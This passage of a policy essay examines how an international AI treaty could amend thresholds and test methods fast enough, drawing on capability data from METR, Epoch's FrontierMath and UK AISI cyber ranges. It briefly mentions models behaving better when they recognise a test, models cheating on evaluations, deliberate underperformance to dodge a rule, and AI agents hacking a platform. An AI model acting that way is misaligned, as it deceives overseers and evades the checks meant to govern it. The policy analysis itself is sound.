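| AI Act, compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Object, but needs 19 others | 3 to 6 months after adoption |
| EU code of practice | AI Office with outside experts | Nothing formal | No fixed period |
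| US controls on model releases | Executive branch | Nothing formal | 19 days between withdrawal and return in 2026 |

### Talks on a wider agreement

As of late November 2026, the EU was still trying to start talks on a global AI agreement. Uuk's newsletter summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU hopes Donald Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make an agreement more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She cited the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of a cross-border incident. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global AI governance with the US Congress but said it would take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asked EU leaders to support.

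In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments together, but neither can write binding rules. There is no public sign that the United States and China are negotiating a treaty on frontier AI. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, not a treaty.

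Any future negotiators will therefore have no existing text on frontier AI to start from, and can choose how the rules will be amended when they draft them. They have good reason to choose more than one amendment procedure, because some AI rules go out of date much faster than others.

### Which rules go out of date first

AI rules fall into roughly four kinds. The lifespans below are rough judgements, since most of the rules are too new to have a track record.

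| Kind of rule | Example | What makes it go out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should be reliable | A change in what people value, or a wholly new kind of system | Decades |
| Duty | Test a model and report serious incidents | Risk moving to a stage or company that the duty does not cover | Several years |
| Test method | A fixed set of questions or simulated attacks | Models mastering the test or recognising it | About a year or two |
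| Numerical threshold | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Better algorithms and cheaper hardware | One to three years |

Broad principles need updating least, so a slow amendment procedure does them little harm. The Council of Europe's definition of AI, for example, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It would include both a chess program and a model that does research on its own.

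Duties also last, as long as they apply at the right moment. Article 16 of the convention refers to testing before first use, which made sense when people assumed that a system could do harm only once somebody was using it. An agent that can attack outside computers while its developer is still testing it breaks that assumption. Governments might then have to apply the duty earlier, which would bring inspectors into private companies' research. Many parliaments would want to vote on such a significant change.

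Drafters can help a duty last by not specifying the method. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. When better tests appear, the duty covers them without an amendment. But as with the safety cases for driverless cars, governments may judge the same evidence differently. If companies decide for themselves what the state of the art is, the duty can end up requiring only what they already do.

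Test methods need the most technical work to replace. A test that every new model passes no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. The first European AI standard took almost three and a half years from request to publication. If a standard containing a specific test took that long, the models it was written for might be several generations old when it was published. Expert bodies that can revise test methods without a treaty amendment are therefore a better fit than even the fastest objection procedure.

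A threshold looks like the easiest rule to update, because only a number has to change, but the right new number may be a matter of dispute. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After t years, developers could match the ability of an original 10^25 FLOP model with this much compute:

10^25 / 2^t FLOP

After three years the figure would be 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold, and regulators would have to lower the threshold to that level to keep covering models of the same ability. But if companies were also spending more on computing, a growing number of models would exceed the old threshold, including some that were no longer unusually capable. Regulators would then have to raise the threshold to keep the rule limited to the few most capable models.

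Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must take better algorithms and more efficient hardware into account, but it still has to choose whether to cover a fixed level of ability or whichever models lead the field. That choice decides which companies bear the costs, so governments that would not object to a change in units may want to object to a new threshold.

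## Would an opt-out procedure keep pace with AI?

Replacing a test or threshold takes six stages under any treaty, and tacit acceptance shortens only one of them. Somebody has to notice that the old standard no longer works, officials have to draft a new one, and governments have to adopt it. The objection window then has to pass, followed by a wait before the new standard enters into force. Finally, each government has to make its own companies comply.

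| Stage | Example of how long it takes | Effect of tacit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a standard is out of date | At least one to two weeks to test a single AI model | None |
| Drafting | Five and a half years for Article 34 bis, on driverless cars | None |
| Adoption and circulation | Nearly four months for Article 34 bis | None |
| Objection window | 12 months under Article 49 | Replaces an open-ended wait for ratifications |
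| Wait before entry into force | 6 months under Article 49 | None, since ratified amendments usually have a wait too |
| National implementation | Up to five years for the driving permits in the 2004 package | None, and it may add time |

The testing time comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which should take a day. In practice it takes longer because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to check whether the model cheated. METR lacks the capacity to test every model, and at one point it listed three recent ones, including GPT-5.5, for which it had no result.

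A few weeks' delay in noticing a change matters little next to years of drafting, but the delay can be much longer if the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and according to the report, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government relying on the public version would have METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasons for them.

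Counting silence as consent can also lengthen the last stage. A government that has to ratify can pass the necessary law before it consents, but one that stays silent may have a treaty duty to test before any domestic agency has the power to order a test.

Several proposals can be in progress at once, so the parties could circulate a revised standard every six months. Each revision would still be at least eighteen months old when it took effect, and two years old when the next one replaced it.

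### How much models improve during a delay

If a capability doubles every d months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

The exponent is the number of doublings during the delay. METR usually measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes.

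| Delay | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months (Article 49) | 6 times | 23 times |

Suppose governments circulated a standard written for models that can finish two-hour tasks. By the time it took effect under Article 49, the leading models could finish twelve-hour tasks if task length grew at the slower rate, or 45-hour tasks if it grew at the faster one.

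The seven-month figure is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 (METR (2026)), and the pace has since picked up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), METR's October assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task length has sped up by the same amount, the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, with a range of 2.3 to 5.4. Task length would then grow about 35-fold over eighteen months, with a range of 10-fold to 210-fold. This conversion is rough because METR's comparison used an index that combines many tests, and the seven-month figure is an average over a longer period.

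In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over eighteen months, the November estimate implies that task length would grow about 5 times, and the February estimate about 14 times. An official who had used the November estimate to plan a treaty amendment would have had to redo the calculation three months into a twelve-month window.

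The growth rates seem more reliable than the time horizons they are calculated from. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about five months of progress if time horizons double every four months, and more than eight months if they double every seven. A treaty threshold set at, say, ten-hour tasks would be subject to the same error.

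Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount is not always equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with length beyond thirty minutes, where the leading models now are, so the formula describes recent progress better than earlier progress.

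A more basic objection is that tests exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. If internal use is the better guide, an eighteen-month delay matters less than the table suggests.

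Which guide is better depends on the danger the standard addresses. Office work is messy and depends on knowledge that models lack, which holds them back. A criminal who uses a model to break into a network can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so results on a well-defined task may be more relevant there. But a treaty would have to choose one measure, and that choice matters more than the procedure. A factor of 33 equals about twenty months of progress at the faster rate in the table and almost three years at the slower one, both longer than Article 49's eighteen months.

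The formula also implies that a month saved at any stage of a revision has the same effect. Suppose a revision takes one month to notice, twelve to draft, one to adopt, eighteen under Article 49 and six to implement, or 38 months in all. At a seven-month doubling time, models improve about 43-fold in that period. Cutting either the Article 49 stage from eighteen months to nine or the drafting from twelve to three would reduce this to about 18-fold. Governments can draft faster without changing the treaty.

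### A test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Suppose governments had circulated a rule under Article 49 that same month, requiring an outside safety review before the release of any model that solved more than a third of Tier 4. This is a generous assumption, because they would have had to skip drafting.

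| Date | Score on Tier 4 | Progress of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Circulated |
| Late 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Window open |
| Spring 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Window still open |
| July 2026 | | Window closes |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Waiting to enter into force |
| January 2027 | | In force |

The middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Epoch had revised the problem set by then, so the last score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the revision cannot explain a rise from 38% to 97.6%.

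GPT-5.4 Pro passed the one-third mark about nine months before the rule would have taken effect, so developers could have released that model and several stronger ones without a review. From January 2027 the rule would have covered every new leading model, which is better than nothing, but it would no longer have distinguished between them. If the treaty had required stricter safeguards at 50% and stricter still at 90%, all of them would have been in the top class at once.

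With a six-month procedure, such as the one for UN vehicle regulations, the rule would have been in force in January 2026, before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. With the longer window, it would have taken effect only after the release.

Two other tests, like Tier 4, leave little or no room to measure further improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports scores of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. A treaty that based its rules on several such tests would have had some become obsolete at the same time.

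Epoch has already produced a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. So the people who run a test can replace it in a few months. But if a treaty named Tier 4, the parties would have to amend it to adopt the replacement, and an amendment circulated in December 2026 would take effect in June 2028.

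A treaty test also has to stay secret, since developers could train a model on the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch withheld the other 20. There is no sign that this access helped OpenAI, because GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the hidden problems than on the ones the company had seen. Every party receives the text of an amendment, so the treaty could name a test but could not print its questions. Most governments would therefore have to decide within twelve months whether to object to a test without being able to read it.

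### When a capability arrives all at once

Mathematics scores climbed over fourteen months, so a government watching them had some warning. Hacking tests have given less warning. AISI tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest network AISI had built, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

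The harder network, which AISI calls Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

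The models had some advantages that an attacker would lack. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do without restrictions, which is also what people setting a safety standard would need to know.

An average growth rate hides jumps like the one from a model that never succeeded to a later model that always did. If governments had circulated a rule based on The Last Ones in April 2026, it would take effect under Article 49 in October 2027. Models beat a network far harder than The Last Ones seven months into the objection window. Under a six-month procedure, the rule would have taken effect in October 2026, a few weeks before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

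Building the Zero Energy test took almost as long as a six-month window, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. The test was still useful because it showed that both models had crossed a line AISI considered important, and a rule requiring extra security above that line would have worked as intended. It also still separates the two models by effort, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A standard that measured the time and money needed to succeed would last longer than one that recorded only a pass or a fail.

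### Can drafters plan for the delay?

Ratification is slower still, as it was for the road traffic convention itself. If an amendment took only three years to ratify, models would by then be 35 times more capable at a seven-month doubling time and 512 times more capable at a four-month one. This is a good reason to prefer tacit acceptance, but eighteen months is still too slow for a test that becomes outdated in fourteen.

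The eighteen-month wait would do little harm, however, if an AI treaty consisted mostly of duties such as incident reporting, which stay up to date for years. But such duties need a rule about which models they cover. That rule is usually a threshold, like the EU's for training compute, and it goes out of date much sooner.

Drafters could also circulate a rule for models that can break into a well-defended network before any such model exists, so that the rule is in place when the first one arrives. Under Article 49, the growth formula implies that they should aim at models 6 to 23 times more capable than today's. Governments may find it easier to accept duties that nobody yet has to meet. But they would be legislating on a forecast, and even AISI, whose job includes testing these models, misjudged how long its own network would hold. A rule aimed too low would take effect after models had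 passed its threshold, while one aimed too high may leave dangerous models uncovered for years.

A treaty can avoid some amendments if its thresholds adjust automatically. There are a few ways to write such a rule, each with a different weakness.

The simplest option is a schedule. The treaty could halve its compute threshold every year, for example, and everyone would know the figure for any future date. But the drafters would have to guess the rate of progress, and errors compound. Suppose they had based a threshold for hacking ability on AISI's November 2025 estimate that this ability doubles every eight months, and the true doubling time was the 4.7 months AISI estimated in February. The threshold would be wrong by a factor of three after eighteen months and nine after three years.

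A threshold can instead be set relative to the leading models, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This needs no forecast, but it does need reliable figures for the largest run, which regulators currently get from the developers themselves. A developer would also find it hard to tell in advance whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals do. A model can also cease to be covered without becoming any safer. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered even though its abilities had not changed. Drafters could prevent this by covering any model that is either close to the leaders or above a fixed level of ability, though the fixed level would again go out of date.

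The third method deals with tests that have become too easy. A treaty could provide that once any model scores above 90% on a test, regulators must presume that every later leading model has the ability the test measures. The developer of each such model would have to meet the strictest duties unless it could show that the model lacked the ability. In the FrontierMath example, this clause would have applied from September 2026 without an amendment. Developers would then bear the burden of finding a better test, and they have the money and expertise to build one. A developer could try to avoid the clause by having its model score badly on purpose, so regulators would need to run the test themselves.

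A government that accepts such a formula, whether a schedule or a presumption, can work out beforehand roughly what it is agreeing to, which it cannot do with a general amendment procedure. But it can object only at the start, not each time the number changes. If the formula turns out to be wrong, the parties have to amend it, which under Article 49 takes another eighteen months.

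## How could an AI agreement use opt-outs and still bind the states that matter?

Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide who may change its rules and what happens to a state that refuses a change. Researchers have written several proposals, with amendment rules that range from a veto for every party to a deal between two governments.

### Amendment rules in existing proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. MIRI published two versions in 2025, one on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one as a research paper. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU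 presumes systemic risk. Smaller runs would be allowed, but Article IV of the website version would require governments to report any above 10^22 FLOP in advance.

The web version sets up an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*. The agency's staff can change the training limits with the Council's approval. If the members do not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could approve a change for every party, even if the United States and China voted against it.

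The main text is much harder to change. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. The same article has a tacit acceptance rule, under which a proposal the Council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. One objection stops the change, whereas blocking a road traffic amendment takes 31 of 91 parties. The rule resembles the one for technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but MIRI's draft has no conference that could overrule the objector. It is unclear whether the 90-day rule covers the main text. If it does not, a party that never replies could hold up an amendment indefinitely.

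MIRI's draft treaty makes its main text hard to amend so that governments cannot weaken the limits under short-term pressure, and makes its details easy to change because AI develops quickly (If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*).

In the paper version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. An amendment takes effect once both agree, with no 90-day rule. The other parties receive the proposal and may send recommendations, but they cannot object. A technical body can change the training limits, but either the United States or China can veto its decisions.

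Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty adapts fastest when few governments have to agree, and these two host most frontier AI development. But every other party would have to accept changes that it could neither block nor refuse. And if the two governments disagreed, neither could tighten a limit that had become too loose.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, set and revise the compute threshold. The institutes would also decide whether a model above it poses an unacceptable risk, in which case governments would have to pause its development. The paper does not explain how institutes from different countries would settle a disagreement. Disagreement seems likely, because the other proposals it reviews suggest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range,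 and intervals between revisions from a couple of months to a year.

A framework convention would put off many of these decisions, because states first agree on general duties and later add protocols with the details. Singapore's foreign minister proposed such a convention on AI safety at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already agree. Each protocol is normally a separate treaty, so a state can stay out by not joining. A protocol on frontier models could still use tacit acceptance for its annex.

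Certification avoids amendments altogether. Under a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, an international organisation would certify states whose domestic rules meet its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The organisation could update a standard without asking any government to ratify it, and a state that ignored the update would risk losing its certification.

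| Proposal | Who changes the technical limits | What an unwilling state can do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, web version | A majority of a fifteen-member Council | Win over other Council members, or withdraw |
| MIRI, paper version | A technical body, if neither the US nor China vetoes | Withdraw |
| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | Not settled |
| Framework convention | Depends on the protocol | Stay out of the protocol |
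| Certification | An international organisation | Give up certification and some AI trade |

None of these proposals includes an opt-out like Article 49's, which lets a state refuse one amendment and otherwise stay in the treaty on the same terms.

### The competitive cost of an opt-out

Norway's refusal of a motorway rule left other countries no worse off. But a state that refuses a limit on AI training may gain from the others' restraint, because its companies can keep building larger models while their competitors stop. The states that accepted the limit still face the danger, since a model built in one country can cause harm in another.

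Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States leads China by about seven months.

Milder rules set a country back less, but the delays can add up. Suppose a safety standard delays each new model by two months, and each delay also holds back the next model. A country with a seven-month lead would lose it with the fourth model. If developers can test one model while they prepare the next, the lead shrinks by only two months in total. Some duties barely affect a country's lead, and protecting models against theft may even help preserve it. Opt-outs from duties like these do little competitive harm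 to the countries that remain bound.

Opt-outs also create a timing problem. Suppose each of two leading states would accept a limit if the other did, but not alone. Under Article 49, a government that stays silent is bound whatever its rival does. Governments tend to reply in the last days of the reply period, so neither would see the other's decision in time. Both might object as a precaution, and the limit would then bind neither, although both wanted it.

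Some form of opt-out still has advantages. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, especially if nobody can physically stop it. A state that refuses one limit but stays in the treaty is also still bound by its other duties, such as reporting incidents.

### What goes in the annex

Numbers and test methods go out of date soonest, so they suit an annex whose amendments take effect unless governments object. But a treaty's effect can depend mostly on a single number. If the agency MIRI proposes lowered its upper limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, it would ban every run that had previously needed only monitoring. A parliament that had approved the treaty might reasonably want a vote on that change.

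Drafters could set a range in the main text and allow the easy procedure only within it. Suppose the annex threshold could move by a factor of ten in either direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Regulators who lowered the threshold at that rate would reach the end of the range in about two years. A single invention could use up most of the range. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving. Allowing a factor of a hundred would make the range last about four years but leave parliaments with less say.

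Voting rules, withdrawal rights and the definition of a leading state belong in the main text. Otherwise a majority could use the opt-out procedure to change them and make itself harder to oppose.

### How long governments should have

Article 49's twelve-month objection window is too long for fast-changing tests, but a very short window encourages governments to object as a precaution. These objections matter less when more of them are needed to block a change. Under MIRI's 90-day rule, one government that needed more time could stop a change for everyone, but if blocking took a third of the parties, the same objection would usually not stop it.

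A treaty could also give some states more time than others to decide whether to opt out. Governments that host frontier developers need to decide quickly, and they are more likely to have experts who can interpret a safety test. A government with no such developer could take a year without weakening the rule much. This unequal treatment would favour states with less capacity.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the parties would need to be able to respond if an outsider started building. That is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. With a six-month window and a month's wait, a government could learn of an amendment, spend three months deciding and still leave the agreement before the amendment took effect.

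### Counting heads or counting compute

If one state can block a decision, it can stop negotiations before they start. In November 2026 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons, who decide by consensus, tried to open negotiations on AI weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

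A threshold of one third of the parties avoids this and treats states as equals. But thirty-one states with no frontier developers could block a limit, while the two states that host nearly all of those developers could not. An AI treaty could correct this by also counting training compute, as the ship safety convention counts tonnage.

Counting compute would create its own problems. A company based in one country may train its models in another, so drafters would have to decide which state the compute belongs to. The figures would come largely from the developers. A state could gain votes by building more data centres, which is an odd incentive for a safety treaty to create. If one state hosted more than half of the compute, a tonnage-style rule would give it a veto.

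Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) openly accepts a dominant state. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work), so its voting rules serve a different purpose from those of a safety treaty. Votes follow investment, and the United States holds 52%. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The United States could therefore block any major decision alone, but it would need allies to pass one. The other founders' 15% would bring the total to 67%, just over the two-thirds needed. The argument for these weights is that the leading state would not join on worse terms, but they would leave most of the world's governments with little influence.

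### What an objector should lose

If a state that objects to an amendment keeps the old rule, governments can consent freely, but a leading state can refuse without penalty and gain a competitive advantage. The other extreme is to make the objector leave the treaty. In MIRI's drafts, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable every cluster of AI chips larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The remaining parties could still use force against it if it went on to develop superintelligence. Few governments would join on those terms unless they shared MIRI's view of the danger. MIRI notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

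A middle course is to take away particular benefits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. The threat is credible because many of the steps in making those chips are each controlled by one to three companies. But it would work far better against a state that has to import its chips than against the United States, whose companies design many of them.

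To keep states in the agreement, benefits also have to last. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents that obey treaties, lists continuing to enforce benefit-sharing promises among the main obstacles to AI agreements. A government may doubt that the leading states will keep sharing once they no longer need its cooperation.

Heavy penalties for opting out would also undermine the argument that silence is consent, because that argument depends on governments being able to refuse. An AI treaty could limit an objector's losses to the matter it objected to, as the ship safety convention does. Other parties could keep out models that do not meet the new standard, while the objector kept all the treaty's other benefits.

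### Emergency changes

If a new model proves far more dangerous than expected, even a six-month window may be too long. In both MIRI versions, the head of the agency's technical body may change the training limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. In the web version a majority is enough, while in the paper version both the United States and China must agree.

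Silence has the opposite effect here, because the measure ends if nobody acts. That suits a decision no government has had a chance to refuse, but it also helps opponents, who need only delay a vote, as Saudi Arabia and its allies did with the carbon price for ships.

The main risk is that one official could stop very expensive work on the basis of weak or secret evidence. The thirty-day limit reduces the damage somewhat, because leading models take months to train and a company could resume an interrupted run. MIRI's drafts do not expressly bar the official from repeating the change on the thirty-first day, but drafters could add a sentence that does.

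### Tightening and loosening

A limit that is too strict costs money and delays useful products, but governments can relax it later, whereas one that is too loose could allow irreversible harm. This is a reason to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The version in MIRI's paper doesn't do this, because both governments must agree to either change.

If limits can only get stricter in practice, however, governments may object to every tightening, or stay out of the treaty, for fear of being stuck with a mistake. Finke therefore wants the parties to plan from the start for the limits to end. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to expire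 on a fixed date can spend the time until then preparing to scale up.

It is not always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a standard. Replacing a compute threshold with a hacking test would add duties for some models and remove them from others. Drafters could count any change as a loosening if it frees even one model from a duty. This rule is cautious, but it would slow the replacement of a bad test with a better one.

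### A sample clause and three cases

The clause below combines these choices. It assumes that the parties elect a Technical Committee with seats for the states that host the leading developers.

1. The Technical Committee may amend the Annex by a two-thirds majority. The Depositary shall send the amendment to every Party on the day of adoption.
2. Any Party may object within six months. A Party that hosts no frontier developer may take six more months to decide, but an objection in that time does not count under paragraphs 3 and 4.
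3. The amendment fails if one third of the Parties object.
4. If the objecting Parties host more than a quarter of frontier training compute, the other Parties have two more months to object. The amendment fails if the objecting Parties then host more than three quarters.
5. An amendment that has not failed binds each Party that has not objected, one month after that Party's last day to do so.
6. An objecting Party remains under the earlier Annex and may accept the amendment at any time. Until then, other Parties may keep out of their markets any model that does not meet the amended Annex.
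7. Paragraphs 2 to 5 do not apply to an amendment that frees any model from a duty. It takes effect when two thirds of the Parties, hosting at least three quarters of frontier training compute, have accepted it in writing.
8. In an emergency, the head of the Secretariat may tighten the Annex for thirty days, and may not repeat the change within a year. If the Technical Committee confirms the change by a two-thirds majority, it stays in force while the Parties consider it under paragraphs 2 to 6.
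9. A Party hosts the developers whose head offices are in its territory, and all the compute that they used for training in the previous calendar year.

Suppose again that the treaty has 91 parties, with 60% of frontier training compute in State A, 30% in State B and the rest spread among a few others. On 1 March the committee lowers the threshold for mandatory testing from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to offset about a year of improvements in algorithms.

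| Objections | Result | Frontier compute under the new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | In force on 1 October | 100% |
| 30 states without frontier developers | In force on 1 October for the other 61 | 100% |
| 31 states without frontier developers | Fails | 0% |
| State A only | In force on 1 December for the other 90 | 40% |
| State A, then State B | Fails | 0% |

If no party objects, the new threshold would take effect seven months after adoption, compared with eighteen months after circulation under Article 49. Seven months is still long enough for the length of task that models can complete to double at METR's older rate. Parties that asked for more time would be bound from 1 April of the following year. They host no frontier developers, so the delay would not exempt any leading company.

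Many small states might object because testing would make AI products more expensive for them, or because they want something in return, such as help with their own testing. Thirty such objections would not reduce the share of compute that the rule covers, but would create thirty places with looser rules. A company could not escape the rule by building a data centre in one of them, because the duty follows its head office. It could move its head office there, but other parties could then keep its models out under paragraph 6.

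The thirty-first objection stops the amendment, even though every state with a frontier developer has accepted it. If some of the thirty-one only needed more time, paragraph 2 lets them get it without objecting. If all of them oppose the amendment, States A and B could still agree to apply the lower threshold between themselves, as the law of treaties generally allows.

If State A objects on 1 September, the last day of the window, paragraph 4 gives the other parties until 1 November to respond. State B can therefore stay silent at first without risking that it alone will be held to the stricter rule. If State B objects in October, the amendment fails and both states remain under the old threshold. If it stays silent, the amendment binds 90 parties, but companies with 60% of the compute remain outside it.

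The other parties could then close their markets to State A's untested models. The pressure on State A would depend on how much its companies earn abroad. But the other parties' own businesses would lose access to some of the best models, and State A might threaten sanctions, as the United States did over the shipping rule. So many governments would probably leave their markets open.

Paragraph 7 protects the states that accept. Loosening the rule for everyone by raising the threshold would require the support of parties with three quarters of the compute, so neither State A nor State B could do it without the other. But if State A hosted 80% of the compute instead of 60%, its objection alone would stop any tightening of the Annex.
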